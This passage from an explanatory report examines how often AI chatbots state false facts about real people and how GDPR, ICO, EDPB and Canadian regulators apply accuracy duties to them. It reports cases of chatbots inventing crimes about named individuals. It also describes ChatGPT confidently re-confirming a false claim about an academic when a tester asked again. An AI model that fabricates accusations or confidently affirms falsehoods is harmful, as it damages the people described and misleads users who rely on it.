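To estimate how many biographies contain an error, let p be the chance that a claim is wrong and n the number of claims. If errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim does not make another more likely, the chance that all n claims are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

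1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a biography with ten claims has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of containing an error. At 3.7% per claim, the chance is about 31%.

| Claims wrong | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% (GPT-5-Thinking with search) | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 3.7% (GPT-5-Thinking without search) | 17% | 31% | 53% |
| 5.7% (o3 with search) | 25% | 44% | 69% |
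| 24.2% (o3 without search) | 75% | 94% | Over 99% |

Errors in a biography are unlikely to be fully independent. If a system confuses two people with the same name, it may get the employer, birthplace and criminal record wrong together. If 3.7% of claims are wrong and each biography contains ten claims, the share of biographies with an error could range from 3.7%, if every affected biography is wrong throughout, to 37%, if none has more than one error. At a given error rate, clustering therefore means that fewer people have errors in their biographies, but those who do have more of them.

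*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports error rates per claim and per answer for systems that retrieve legal texts and answer questions from them. One system, which combined GPT-5 with a keyword search, answered 149 questions about the GDPR, with an average of 17.9 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one such claim. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers would be affected. Half of the 30 affected answers had more than one faulty claim, which suggests some clustering. Because the questions were about law, these figures test the arithmetic but don't give an error rate for statements about people.

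OpenAI's figures for real use need more careful reading because the two rates count different things. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, GPT-5-Thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. An average response had 7.2 correct claims, which implies about 7.5 claims in all. If errors were independent, around 29% of responses would contain at least one error. The 4.8% figure is much lower, probably because it excludes responses with only minor errors. o3 got 12.7% of claims wrong, and 22.0% of its responses contained a major error.

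Rates from different tests are also hard to compare. According to Aigazine's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card, GPT-5-Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of responses. In the earlier chart, the model with that name got four times as high a share of claims wrong but made major errors in a smaller share of responses. The prompts, the marking or the model must have changed between the two tests. In the later test, GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5-Thinking, with 0.8% of claims wrong and a major error in 5.8% of responses.

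### Google's AI Overviews

Oumi, a startup that offers tools for building AI models, ran the best-known outside measurement of AI search summaries at the request of *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi made 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA questions. In October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the overviews, 85% of them were correct, compared with 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

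According to Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, software entered each question in Google, photographed the overview and collected the passages it cited. GPT-5 then compared the overview with the known answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. Oumi analysed an overview only if all its links led to specific passages that the software could find, which left 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3.

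Of these, 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and had every claim supported by the cited passages. Another 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim. The cited passages supported 67% of individual claims. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a reader who follows the links can't confirm it.

The links appeared to support answers less often as accuracy improved. The Decoder reported that the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the links rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. Webb gives the same percentages in a comparison of 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews from both models, but as shares of all the overviews, correct or not. As shares of the correct overviews, they come to about 42% and 60%. The trend is the same, but it rests on a far smaller sample than 4,326 searches.

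Google said that the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson argued that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for, and preferred SimpleQA Verified, which Google built from about a quarter of the questions. Webb replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two versions. That addresses the complaint about wrong answers reasonably well, but not the one about typical searches, because both versions consist of deliberately hard questions. DigitalToday reports that Google also told reporters it selects among several models for AI Overviews and sometimes uses lighter, faster ones. Particle News mentions an internal Google test in which Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time, though Google says that AI Overviews do better than the model alone.

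Critics also objected to the use of one AI model to judge another. Oumi had people check a small sample of the judgments. On 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi made no false positive judgments and about 3% false negative ones. That is reassuring, but the sample is small for a figure as precise as 39%. Oumi also had to guess what Google had given Gemini to read. If Gemini used other parts of a cited page, some claims that Oumi classed as unsupported did have a source.

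Google's objection about typical searches matters most for estimates of total errors. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, reports an estimate of about 616 million inaccurate summaries a day, based on multiplying five trillion searches a year by an assumed 50% that produce an overview and by the 9% error rate. Most searches are probably easier than SimpleQA questions, so the true number could be much lower.

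The 91% may overstate how accurate overviews are about the people they name. To get that figure, Oumi checked only whether the overview answered the question correctly. If someone asks where a musician was born, and the overview gives the right town but wrongly adds another man's criminal conviction, it counts as correct. The check on support might not catch the addition either, just as it would have missed the error in Bing's paragraph about Jeffery Battle.

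### Which people and errors the tests leave out

The biography tests use notable people because testers need reliable answers to check against. Staufer found that models had learned more about people with a larger presence on the web, so the published error rates probably understate errors about a local councillor or a court reporter. Testing private individuals the same way would require compiling and verifying their personal data. Testers could instead ask about invented names and count every specific claim as an error, much as Ferrando and colleagues did with a made-up basketball player. That would show how often a model declines to answer, without exposing anyone's personal data. It would not cover people whose names are slightly familiar to the model, who are probably most at risk.

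Names shared by several people need a separate test, because a test of only distinctive names can't measure how often a system combines facts about two people with the same name.

Much of the written record about people like Bernklau and Holmen is in German or Norwegian, while the examples OpenAI gave the Canadian regulators are in English. Some developers do test other languages. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that 12.1% of Claude Mythos Preview's answers were incorrect on ECLeKTic, a test in 12 languages. ECLeKTic covers general knowledge, so it cannot replace a test of biographies in those languages.

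The way a user phrases a question also affects the risk. A question can contain a false assumption, such as "Why was she dismissed?" when she was not. Das and colleagues found that such questions were especially likely to produce hallucinations, although only 13 of the 317 questions in their main test were of this kind. The biography prompts in OpenAI's tests are neutral, but Volokh asked for at least five cases of harassment, which pushed the model to supply accusations.

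A claim-level error rate gives every error the same weight, as does the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. OpenAI's count of major errors partly corrects this, but it does not show how many of those errors were accusations against real people. Neither do results on the medical, legal and financial questions, where a wrong answer is likely to harm the user rather than someone else.

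## What does data protection law mean by accuracy?

The GDPR's accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d), applies to each piece of personal data, and the regulation sets no maximum error rate. A company therefore cannot answer a complaint about an invented criminal conviction by pointing to a good test score. But the article contains qualifications, and regulators, campaigners and academics disagree about how far these excuse a company whose chatbot makes mistakes.

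### The wording of Article 5(1)(d)

Personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Controllers must also take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify, without delay, any data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". British law uses the same words.

The GDPR does not define "accurate". Christakis quotes the ICO's explanation that data should not be "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". The word "misleading" matters when a system merges two people, as Bing did with the two Battles, because the result can mislead even if every detail is true of one of them. The explanation covers only matters of fact, and the ICO accepts that a record of someone's opinion need not be factually correct.

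The duty to update data applies only "where necessary". An archive may keep a 1998 staff list as it was, but this limit does not excuse a chatbot that names someone's 1998 employer when asked where they work now.

"Every reasonable step" most naturally means that one good safeguard does not excuse the lack of another, but a controller need not take steps whose burden is out of all proportion to the harm. An invented murder conviction justifies far more effort than a wrong graduation year. The reference to purposes means that the same data can be accurate enough for one use but not another. A person's approximate age may be enough for a survey, but a pension fund needs the date of birth.

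Much of the disagreement is about how these parts fit together. The word "reasonable" does not appear in the opening requirement that data be accurate, only in the later part about erasing and correcting inaccurate data. A strict reader relies on the opening words and treats the rest as an additional duty to erase or correct errors. A flexible reader treats the whole provision as a duty to make reasonable efforts, arguing that no organisation that holds data on millions of people can avoid every error.

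Under Article 5(2), the controller must be able to show that it complies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, restates this duty in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A provider therefore needs evidence that its steps were reasonable. Producing that evidence would be hard for a company that had never measured how often its model was wrong about people. OpenAI had not measured this for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

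### Why a false statement is still personal data

An invented conviction can be personal data even though it corresponds to nothing in the person's life. The definition of personal data does not require the information to be true, and the EDPB's opinion expressly includes inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically. The right to rectification would also have no purpose if only true statements counted as personal data.

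The statement must still relate to a particular person, and some outputs only appear to do so. In *AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism*, Barczentewicz gives the example of a question about "John Smith". The model may infer that he is a man and estimate his year of birth from the seniority of his job title, without having learned anything about any actual John Smith.

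In Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case, by contrast, the details left no doubt about whom ChatGPT's story described. According to the complaint noyb (2025) filed for him in Norway, the story, about two murdered boys, correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

### noyb: no accuracy, no descriptions of people

noyb's position is that a company may not use a system to describe people if the system cannot describe them accurately. Such a system "cannot be used to generate data about individuals", its lawyer Maartje de Graaf said in Verdict's *ChatGPT hit with GDPR complaint*. She added that technology has to follow the law, and not the other way round.

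This argument has force because the GDPR contains no exemption for technology that cannot comply. A credit reference agency that could not correct its files would not be allowed to keep selling them with a notice that some were wrong. The notice would not help the people in the files, because they are not the ones reading it. The warning under a chatbot's text box has the same problem, because the person described in the output usually does not see it.

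noyb even treats the warning as an admission. Its complaint quotes OpenAI's terms, which say that output may "not accurately reflect real people, places, or facts", and concludes that OpenAI is in essence saying it cannot comply with the accuracy principle. A disclaimer "does not make the law go away", noyb told Euronews (2025).

The quotation doesn't fully support that conclusion. A company that says its answers are sometimes wrong has admitted to errors, but not to skipping a reasonable step. noyb itself describes the duty in terms of effort, arguing in its complaint that OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to ensure that what its model reproduced was accurate.

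noyb's reading also need not lead to a ban on chatbots. A provider could comply by having the system decline to describe people about whom it lacks reliable information, at the cost of some correct answers.

OpenAI told Euronews that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with web search. This may be a good answer about the present product, but OpenAI also knows from its own tests that search makes biographies much more accurate. Once a provider knows this, it is harder to argue that offering biographies without search is reasonable.

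### The ICO: the purpose sets the standard

The ICO starts from the law's reference to the purposes for which personal data are processed. In its April 2024 consultation, where it described its thinking as still emerging, the ICO said that a tool for inventing game plots needs to be less accurate than one for summarising complaints.

A single accuracy standard would not suit every use. A translation of a newspaper article should repeat what the article says about a politician, even if the article is wrong. Christakis adds brainstorming, grammar correction and creative writing as everyday uses that carry little risk of breaching the accuracy principle. Some of these uses would be unlawful under a standard strict enough for summarising a social worker's case file, where a standard loose enough for fiction would be dangerous.

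The ICO asks for considerably more than a warning, although critics sometimes read it as saying that a warning is enough. If a developer builds a model for a purpose that does not need accuracy, the ICO expects the developer to stop people from using the model for purposes that do. The developer could write limits into its contracts with deployers, or analyse how customers use the model. For consumer products, the ICO suggests monitoring users' queries or the answers they share publicly, and researching whether users understand the information about accuracy and act on it. If a provider found that users were treating a story generator as a reference work, it would have to make changes.

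The ICO also warns that the developer and the deployer are both likely to be in breach if inaccurate training data contribute to inaccurate outputs that have consequences for individuals. That warning does not cover the Turley accusation, which had no source in the training text, but the general duty to match the product's accuracy to its use still applies.

The approach is weakest at protecting the person described. Its safeguards work by making users more careful, but one careless user can still cancel that person's concert or reject their job application.

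### Hamburg: duties attach to the output

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper published in July 2024 by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that a language model stores no personal data. On this view, people cannot demand that a company correct the model, but they can make demands about the whole system's inputs and outputs.

The paper bases its argument on tokens, the pieces into which software splits text. In the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), the name becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the last word becomes "gel" and "ogen". The model holds numbers that reflect which tokens tend to follow which. After "Mü", "ller" is more likely in some contexts, and "he", which completes "Mühe" ("effort"), is more likely in others. The model does not contain the name as a whole.

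The authority then compares tokens with items that the EU's Court of Justice recognises as personal data, such as IP addresses, examination answers and vehicle identification numbers. Unlike a fragment such as "ller", each of those points to a particular person or to something belonging to them. Researchers have made models reproduce personal details from their training text, but the authority replies that such attacks take expertise and usually access to the training data for comparison. The court counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not require disproportionate effort.

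This view is attractive in practice because it puts the duty where the harm occurs and where a company can act quickly. A filter can stop a false accusation from reaching users today, while retraining a large model for every complaint would be slow and expensive and might not work. noyb wants more than filtering, and in Holmen's case it asked the regulator to order OpenAI to fine-tune the model itself.

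Some critics thought Hamburg's paper left people without protection. Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm argued that, under its approach, chatbot providers would not be responsible for false outputs about public figures. Christakis replies that the paper in fact requires companies to honour people's rights over outputs.

Hamburg's claim about storage is less convincing. A printed biography also consists of letters that mean nothing individually, yet it contains information about its subject. The relationships between the pieces sometimes preserve a fact. Critics cited by Christakis point to Donald Trump's date of birth, which appears so often online that a model can supply it on request, without any attack. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews research showing that models store certain facts, including personal data.

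The Hamburg authority may have abandoned its claim about storage. Pesch (2025) reports, based on accounts from two independent sources, that it expressly did so at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's use of personal data to train AI. The authority's argument for concentrating on outputs could still hold, because it does not depend on that claim.

### What the European regulators have agreed

In 2023, several national regulators were investigating ChatGPT. OpenAI had no EU office that would have put one of them in charge, so the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate their work. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) rejects two common defences. Companies cannot justify breaking the GDPR by claiming that compliance is technically impossible, and being transparent about the system's limits helps users but does not satisfy the accuracy principle.

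The taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes the data to train ChatGPT, and not necessarily to provide accurate facts. But it observed that the way OpenAI trains the model can lead to invented outputs, and that users are "likely" to take answers about individuals as accurate whether or not they are. According to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, the taskforce wanted OpenAI to tell users that the system generates text by probability, that its reliability is limited, and that the text may be biased or made up.

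This is the closest European regulators have come to a joint answer to the main dispute, and it supports noyb's position on disclaimers. The report does not specify an acceptable error rate or whether abstention, retrieval or a filter would satisfy the duty. It also does not adopt noyb's conclusion that an inaccurate system must not describe people at all.

The report is also only preliminary. Hummel and Varghese (2024) noted in *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* that national investigations were still under way and that the findings represented a "common denominator" among the authorities. The report covers investigations up to February 2024, before many of the improvements in accuracy described above.

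In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous, since data protection law does not apply to anonymous information. The EDPB answered that December, in Opinion 28/2024, that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting personal data about the people in its training data, and an insignificant chance of obtaining such data from queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

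According to the opinion, personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to provide information about people. A model designed to supply personal data from its training when asked about a specific person can never count as anonymous. This conflicts with Hamburg's general rule that models store no personal data. A chatbot that gives a celebrity's birthday without searching the web would probably not count as anonymous, though a model trained only to sort invoices might.

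The two documents also differ on what a deployer must check. Hamburg's paper says that unlawful training by the developer does not make the deployer's use of the model unlawful. If personal data remain in the model, the EDPB expects the deployer to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer broke the law.

None of the four questions put to the EDPB concerned accuracy, so the opinion doesn't address how accurate an answer must be. National regulators have begun to provide guidance. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) reports that the Swedish regulator now treats the accuracy principle as a practical tool against hallucinations and recommends retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review. Germany's federal regulator held a consultation on personal data in AI models in the summer of 2025. BABL AI's *EDPB Taskforce Report Highlights GDPR Compliance Issues for ChatGPT* reports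 that no binding guidance had replaced the taskforce's conclusions by February 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI on such data. The proposal would not change the wording of Article 5(1)(d).

### Who decides what a chatbot is for?

If the purpose sets the standard of accuracy, a provider has a reason to describe its purpose in undemanding terms. It could call its product a text generator, say that text generators need not be truthful, and leave users to ask for biographies at their own risk.

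Formally, the provider sets the purpose, because a controller is by definition the party that decides why it processes data. But the taskforce's remark that OpenAI's purpose is to train ChatGPT describes only one stage. When a customer asks the finished system about Holmen, OpenAI is supplying an answer, no longer training on the articles it collected, and the purpose of that has to be judged separately.

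Providers' own descriptions also undermine the modest version. OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that models may learn from personal information to recognise public figures, which helps them give more accurate answers. It also tests its models on biographies and publishes the results when they improve. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) records that Microsoft advertised Bing's chatbot as being like a research assistant that would give users an actual answer, but also warned that its responses might be incomplete or inaccurate. A company that advertises its product as a research assistant has difficulty claiming later that it was only meant for entertainment.

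A better test, which the ICO's text suggests, is whether users rely on a model for information or for inspiration, regardless of how the provider describes the model. The answer can differ from one request to the next. If a user asks for a comic short story in which the mayor steals the town's Christmas tree, the user knows the theft is invented. If the same user asks who the mayor is, an answer that includes the invented theft makes a false statement of fact. The provider can often distinguish these requests by their wording, and could hold the system to a higher standard of accuracy for factual ones.

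Some uses are harder to classify as factual or fictional. A user may ask for a "dramatic" profile of a real person, or send a fictional scene to someone who takes it for news. A provider that cannot tell such uses apart can decline the requests. But a provider that answers millions of factual questions about people cannot plausibly claim that its product is not meant to provide facts.

### The case against a strict reading

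According to Barczentewicz, some privacy activists argue that language models are illegal in the EU. They reason that the models can produce false statements about people and that some of these statements breach the GDPR. In their view, a provider could therefore act lawfully only by making such statements technically impossible, which nobody can yet do.

He argues that the accuracy principle cannot be an absolute duty, because privacy and data protection are not absolute rights. In his view, a provider does not have to make false statements impossible, but it breaches the principle if it fails to take proportionate steps within its powers. He lists measures that the major American and European developers already use, including removing personal data from training text, training models to refuse questions about people who are not public figures, and filtering answers.

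What counts as proportionate depends on how valuable the tools are, and Barczentewicz considers two views of them. If they are mainly creative, there is a good argument that the accuracy principle does not apply directly to their outputs, just as it does not apply directly to a caricature. But stricter limits on training data and more prominent warnings would also do society less harm, so the law could require them. If the tools are mainly for finding information, such limits would do more harm. He prefers the second view because it matches how people use chatbots and where developers are taking them.

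Barczentewicz and noyb agree that people use chatbots to look up facts. noyb argues that the law should therefore be strict, while Barczentewicz argues for leniency by analogy with search engines. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice applied data protection law to Google and required it to act within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", for instance by removing certain links from the results for a person's name when that person asked. The court did not require Google to keep its index free of personal data. Barczentewicz asks readers to imagine that regulators had imposed much harsher rules in 1998 and prevented the benefits that search later brought.

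The analogy is useful but incomplete. A search engine directs readers to pages that other people wrote, and someone libelled on one of those pages can pursue its publisher. Turley had no such publisher to pursue. A chatbot provider also has more control over its answers than a search engine has over the web, so a duty that depends on a company's powers and capabilities could require more of the chatbot provider. By 2024 ChatGPT had about 180 million users, according to William Fry, which made it hardly comparable to the search engines of 1998.

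Holmen has an argument even under the lenient reading, because he was not a public figure and Barczentewicz describes teaching a model to decline questions about such people as standard practice. A single failure does not prove that OpenAI neglected this measure, but the company would have to show what it had done.

### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues make the opposite criticism, that the law covers too little. Their concern is what they call careless speech: text that answers a factual question, that an ordinary reader would take as authoritative, and that shows too little regard for truth. It may contain an invented fact, but it may also leave out vital context, present one school of thought as the only one, misreport its sources, or give no sign of uncertainty.

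The paper treats libel and similar injuries as problems that existing law already recognises. Its concern is small errors that only an expert would notice, which add up and gradually damage science, education and shared knowledge. The accuracy principle does not cover most of these errors, because it protects only living people, and only against false data about themselves. For example, a chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle or oversimplifies a medical debate does not breach anyone's data protection rights.

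Wachter and colleagues searched EU law for a wider duty to tell the truth and found little. Existing duties bind particular professions, sectors or public bodies and seldom apply to private companies. The researchers therefore propose a new legal duty for providers to minimise careless speech. In their view, the most promising precedent is a German Federal Court of Justice ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

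A general duty of this kind would need someone to decide what is true, which is easy for a birthday but difficult for a contested question in history. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that observers can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is careless, and they want open, democratic processes to help define the standard. Free expression could also suffer if a state body ruled on disputed subjects. But Wachter and colleagues' list is a useful addition to the accuracy principle when applied to statements about individuals. An answer that reports a criminal charge but omits the acquittal is incomplete by their definition and misleading by the ICO's.

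### Can the pursuit of accuracy do harm?

Li and colleagues argue that regulators, including the ICO, rely too heavily on accuracy as a cure for hallucination. In what they call the accuracy paradox, users trust a system more and check it less as it becomes more reliable, so its remaining errors do more damage.

Users could believe more false answers after a system becomes more accurate if they also check its answers less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives 1,000 answers about people, that 10% are false, and that users check half of all answers and catch every error they check. They will believe 50 false answers. If the error rate falls to 6% but users now check only a tenth of the answers, they will believe 54.

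The effect depends on the numbers. If the error rate falls to 2%, users will believe at most 20 false answers in 1,000, even if they never check anything. Li and colleagues make a conceptual argument, so which case is closer to reality remains open. They say developers should continue to improve accuracy, and they want regulators to add other safeguards, such as having systems express uncertainty.

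Their criticism applies better to the ICO's suggestion that providers publish their products' statistical accuracy than to the legal principle. A user who reads that a chatbot is right 99% of the time may become less careful with an answer about someone like Bernklau. The legal principle, in Article 5(1)(d), concerns whether a statement about a particular person is correct, and correcting the statement does that person no harm.

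### Canada, Quebec and India

Laws outside Europe differ on whether accuracy matters before someone uses the data to make a decision, a question that hardly arises in Europe.

| Law | When the duty applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Whenever a controller processes personal data | Accurate data, with every reasonable step to correct errors, in view of the purposes |
| Canada's federal private-sector privacy law | Whenever an organisation uses personal information | Information as accurate, complete and up to date as its purposes need |
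| Quebec's private-sector privacy law | When a business uses the information to make a decision about the person | Accurate and up-to-date information at that time |
| India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 | When the data are likely to be used for a decision affecting the person, or disclosed to another organisation that controls data | Complete, accurate and consistent data |

Like the ICO's test, the Canadian federal test makes the required accuracy of information depend on the purpose. Four Canadian regulators, including British Columbia's privacy regulator, OIPC BC, applied a test of this kind to ChatGPT in a joint report published in 2026. They asked whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps over the information it "generates about individuals", so they did not limit the duty to information a company has collected.

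A duty tied to decisions fits chatbots less well, because the provider seldom makes the decision. The First Nation near Halifax relied on a summary generated by Google when it cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert. Under a rule like Quebec's, the duty would most naturally apply to an organisation that uses such a summary to decide about someone, and much less clearly to the company that generated it. India's rule could also cover the provider, because it requires only that the data are likely to be used for a decision, without specifying who makes it. A provider that knows employers and landlords look people up on its chatbot would have trouble arguing that such use is unlikely.

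## What have privacy regulators decided?

In May 2026 three Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI had broken their accuracy rules with two early ChatGPT models. In Europe, the best-known complaints about false statements have gone to the Irish regulator, which was still handling the most serious of them in October 2026. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for other breaches, but a court in Rome annulled the decision because the regulator no longer had authority over the case.

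### The Canadian investigation

In April 2023 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the federal regulator, began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had used someone's personal information without consent. A month later it closed that complaint and started a broader investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four published their joint report, PIPEDA Findings #2026-002, on 6 May 2026.

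The regulators examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. They considered safeguards that OpenAI had added since then, but did not assess later models, image and video generation, or products that other companies build with OpenAI's technology. OpenAI has retired both models, and ChatGPT users can no longer choose them. The regulators noted that the same reasoning may apply to other models built and released in a similar way.

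OpenAI argued that Canadian privacy laws do not cover answers that people generate for personal or domestic purposes. If the regulators had agreed, the laws would not have covered most questions that people ask about a neighbour or a new acquaintance. The regulators replied that the exemption protects individuals, whereas OpenAI is an organisation running a commercial service.

### Were 20% to 50% of the answers wrong?

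OpenAI had never tested how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about people, so the regulators used its GPT-4 technical report. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 in nine categories, including history, science, business and code, and found it 70 to 80% accurate, depending on the category. GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average, or roughly 51 to 61%. The regulators inferred that 20 to 50% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, depending on the model and the subject.

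OpenAI objected that the nine tests measured neither the accuracy of the whole system nor the accuracy of answers containing personal information. The objection is statistically sound, because a test of mathematics or code can't predict how often a chatbot gets a mayor's career wrong. It would therefore be a mistake to quote the range as an error rate for statements about people.

The objection did not help OpenAI much, because the regulators' case did not depend on the exact figure. They faulted the company for having no evidence that its answers about people were more accurate than its other answers.

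The regulators also criticised the text used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of it came from social media and discussion forums, where people post subjective and often biased remarks about one another. They considered such sources poorly suited to a model that would answer factual questions. This criticism applies only when a model repeats a falsehood from its sources.

### Which purpose counts?

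None of the four Canadian laws requires every answer to be correct. The federal standard depends on the purpose, which OpenAI described modestly as developing and offering models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word.

The regulators looked at what OpenAI allowed people to do with ChatGPT. Its usage policies prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment without human review, but not from using ChatGPT to support those decisions. The policies also let anyone ask for a person's biography. An error may cause only embarrassment in a wedding speech, but the same error could lead an employer or landlord to reject someone's application.

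The regulators concluded that users need to know how accurate ChatGPT's information about people is so they can judge whether it is accurate enough for their purpose. Under this reasoning, OpenAI could not lower the accuracy standard by calling ChatGPT a text generator.

### The small grey disclaimer

OpenAI told the regulators that it displayed prominent warnings in ChatGPT and repeated them in its terms of use, privacy policy and help pages. The regulators checked this in the federal office's technical laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024, using ChatGPT as an ordinary user would.

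The permanent notice read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It appeared in small grey type at the bottom of the page, under the box where users type, not next to the answer. The regulators thought many users might not see it.

Some answers themselves contained caveats, such as the date of the model's last update or a suggestion to check news sources, but ChatGPT did not add these by default. In some tests they came with the first answers, then stopped and did not return even when the tester logged out and resumed the conversation later. A caveat about dates is also a poor warning against hallucination, since it suggests that a fact may be old, not that the model may have made it up.

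ChatGPT's confident tone added to the problem. In one test, it wrongly said that an academic had been involved in a research project, and when the tester asked it to confirm this, it confidently did so. Asking again is the easiest check a user can make, but in this case it would have made the false claim more convincing.

Users also had difficulty checking answers against other sources. GPT-3.5 never gave its sources, and GPT-4 gave links only when it searched the web, which it didn't always do. Without a link or citation, a user can't tell whether a statement came from a newspaper, came from a forum post or had no source. The regulators welcomed the links but found that GPT-4 with web search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 when asked the same questions.

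They concluded that OpenAI had failed in four ways:

- It did not warn users adequately that information about people might be inaccurate, or tell them how inaccurate.
- It had not established how accurate that information was.
- It did not tell users clearly and consistently that they needed to verify it.
- When it gave no sources, it left users without enough information to do so.

All four failures concern what OpenAI measured and what it told its users. The Canadian regulators did not hold that a single false accusation, however serious, breaks the law by itself. They also did not rule out counting a warning towards compliance, so a provider could read their report as a guide to writing a better warning. The European taskforce on ChatGPT took a stricter view of warnings. The Canadian approach, like the ICO's, protects the person described only if users check what they read.

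### Four regulators and four laws

The regulators shared their evidence, but each applied its own law.

| Regulator | When its accuracy rule applies | Finding on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (federal) | Whenever an organisation uses personal information | Breach, conditionally resolved |
| Alberta | When an organisation collects, uses or discloses personal information | Breach |
| British Columbia | When the organisation is likely to use the information for a decision about the person, or to disclose it to another organisation | Breach where the output served such a decision or went to another organisation |
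| Quebec | When a business uses the information to make a decision about the person | No breach found |

Quebec's accuracy rule applies only when inaccurate information is used to make decisions about people, and the province's regulator had no evidence that ChatGPT had done this. The regulator did not find that ChatGPT's answers were accurate, and it encouraged OpenAI to follow the joint recommendations on accuracy.

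The federal office called the accuracy complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning it found a breach but accepted OpenAI's later changes and promises as a sufficient remedy, provided OpenAI keeps to them.

OpenAI had introduced a tool that masks identifying details in training text and a web search feature that links to sources, and it had published tests of accuracy on statements about people. It also promised to write a blog post for Canadians, promote it in the Canadian media and link it to an updated help article called "Does ChatGPT tell the truth?". According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, OpenAI will report to the regulators every quarter until it has met its commitments.

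The federal office had weaker grounds for treating the problem as resolved than for finding a breach. It acknowledged that web search does not fully address its concerns, because search is optional and does not always run. It found GPT-5's much lower error rates reassuring, but only one of the three tests behind those rates used biographies, and those were of notable people. The commitments with deadlines cover openness, access to data, retention and children's privacy, and none sets a target for accuracy.

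British Columbia and Alberta classed the overall complaint as unresolved because OpenAI had trained its models on text collected from the web without the consent their laws require.

### How European cases reach one authority

National regulators enforce the GDPR across the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Each can normally act on its own territory. But when a company's processing affects people in several countries and the company has its main or only establishment in one of them, that country's regulator becomes the lead authority. It takes the binding decisions in cooperation with the other regulators concerned, and the company deals with a single authority, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop.

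A company with no establishment in the area has no lead authority and must answer to every national regulator. OpenAI was in this position when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, according to the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the court that later heard the Italian case. The Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, formally recognised that subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024. By then, several countries had opened investigations into ChatGPT.

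The GDPR has no explicit rule for what should happen to a pending case when a lead authority first appears. The EDPB, the board of European regulators, concluded in its Opinion 8/2019 that the case should move to the lead authority unless the first regulator has already reached a final decision. The opinion is not law, but the Rome court treated it as an authoritative guide.

The GDPR also has exceptions. A national regulator may keep a case that concerns only an establishment in its own country, or that substantially affects people only there. It may take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people, and it may act if the lead authority decides not to handle the case.

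### Italy's order and fine

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), describes its case against OpenAI in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), better known as Decision 755.

On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, first investigated this leak but soon raised wider concerns, including that ChatGPT's information about people was not always accurate. On 30 March, it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

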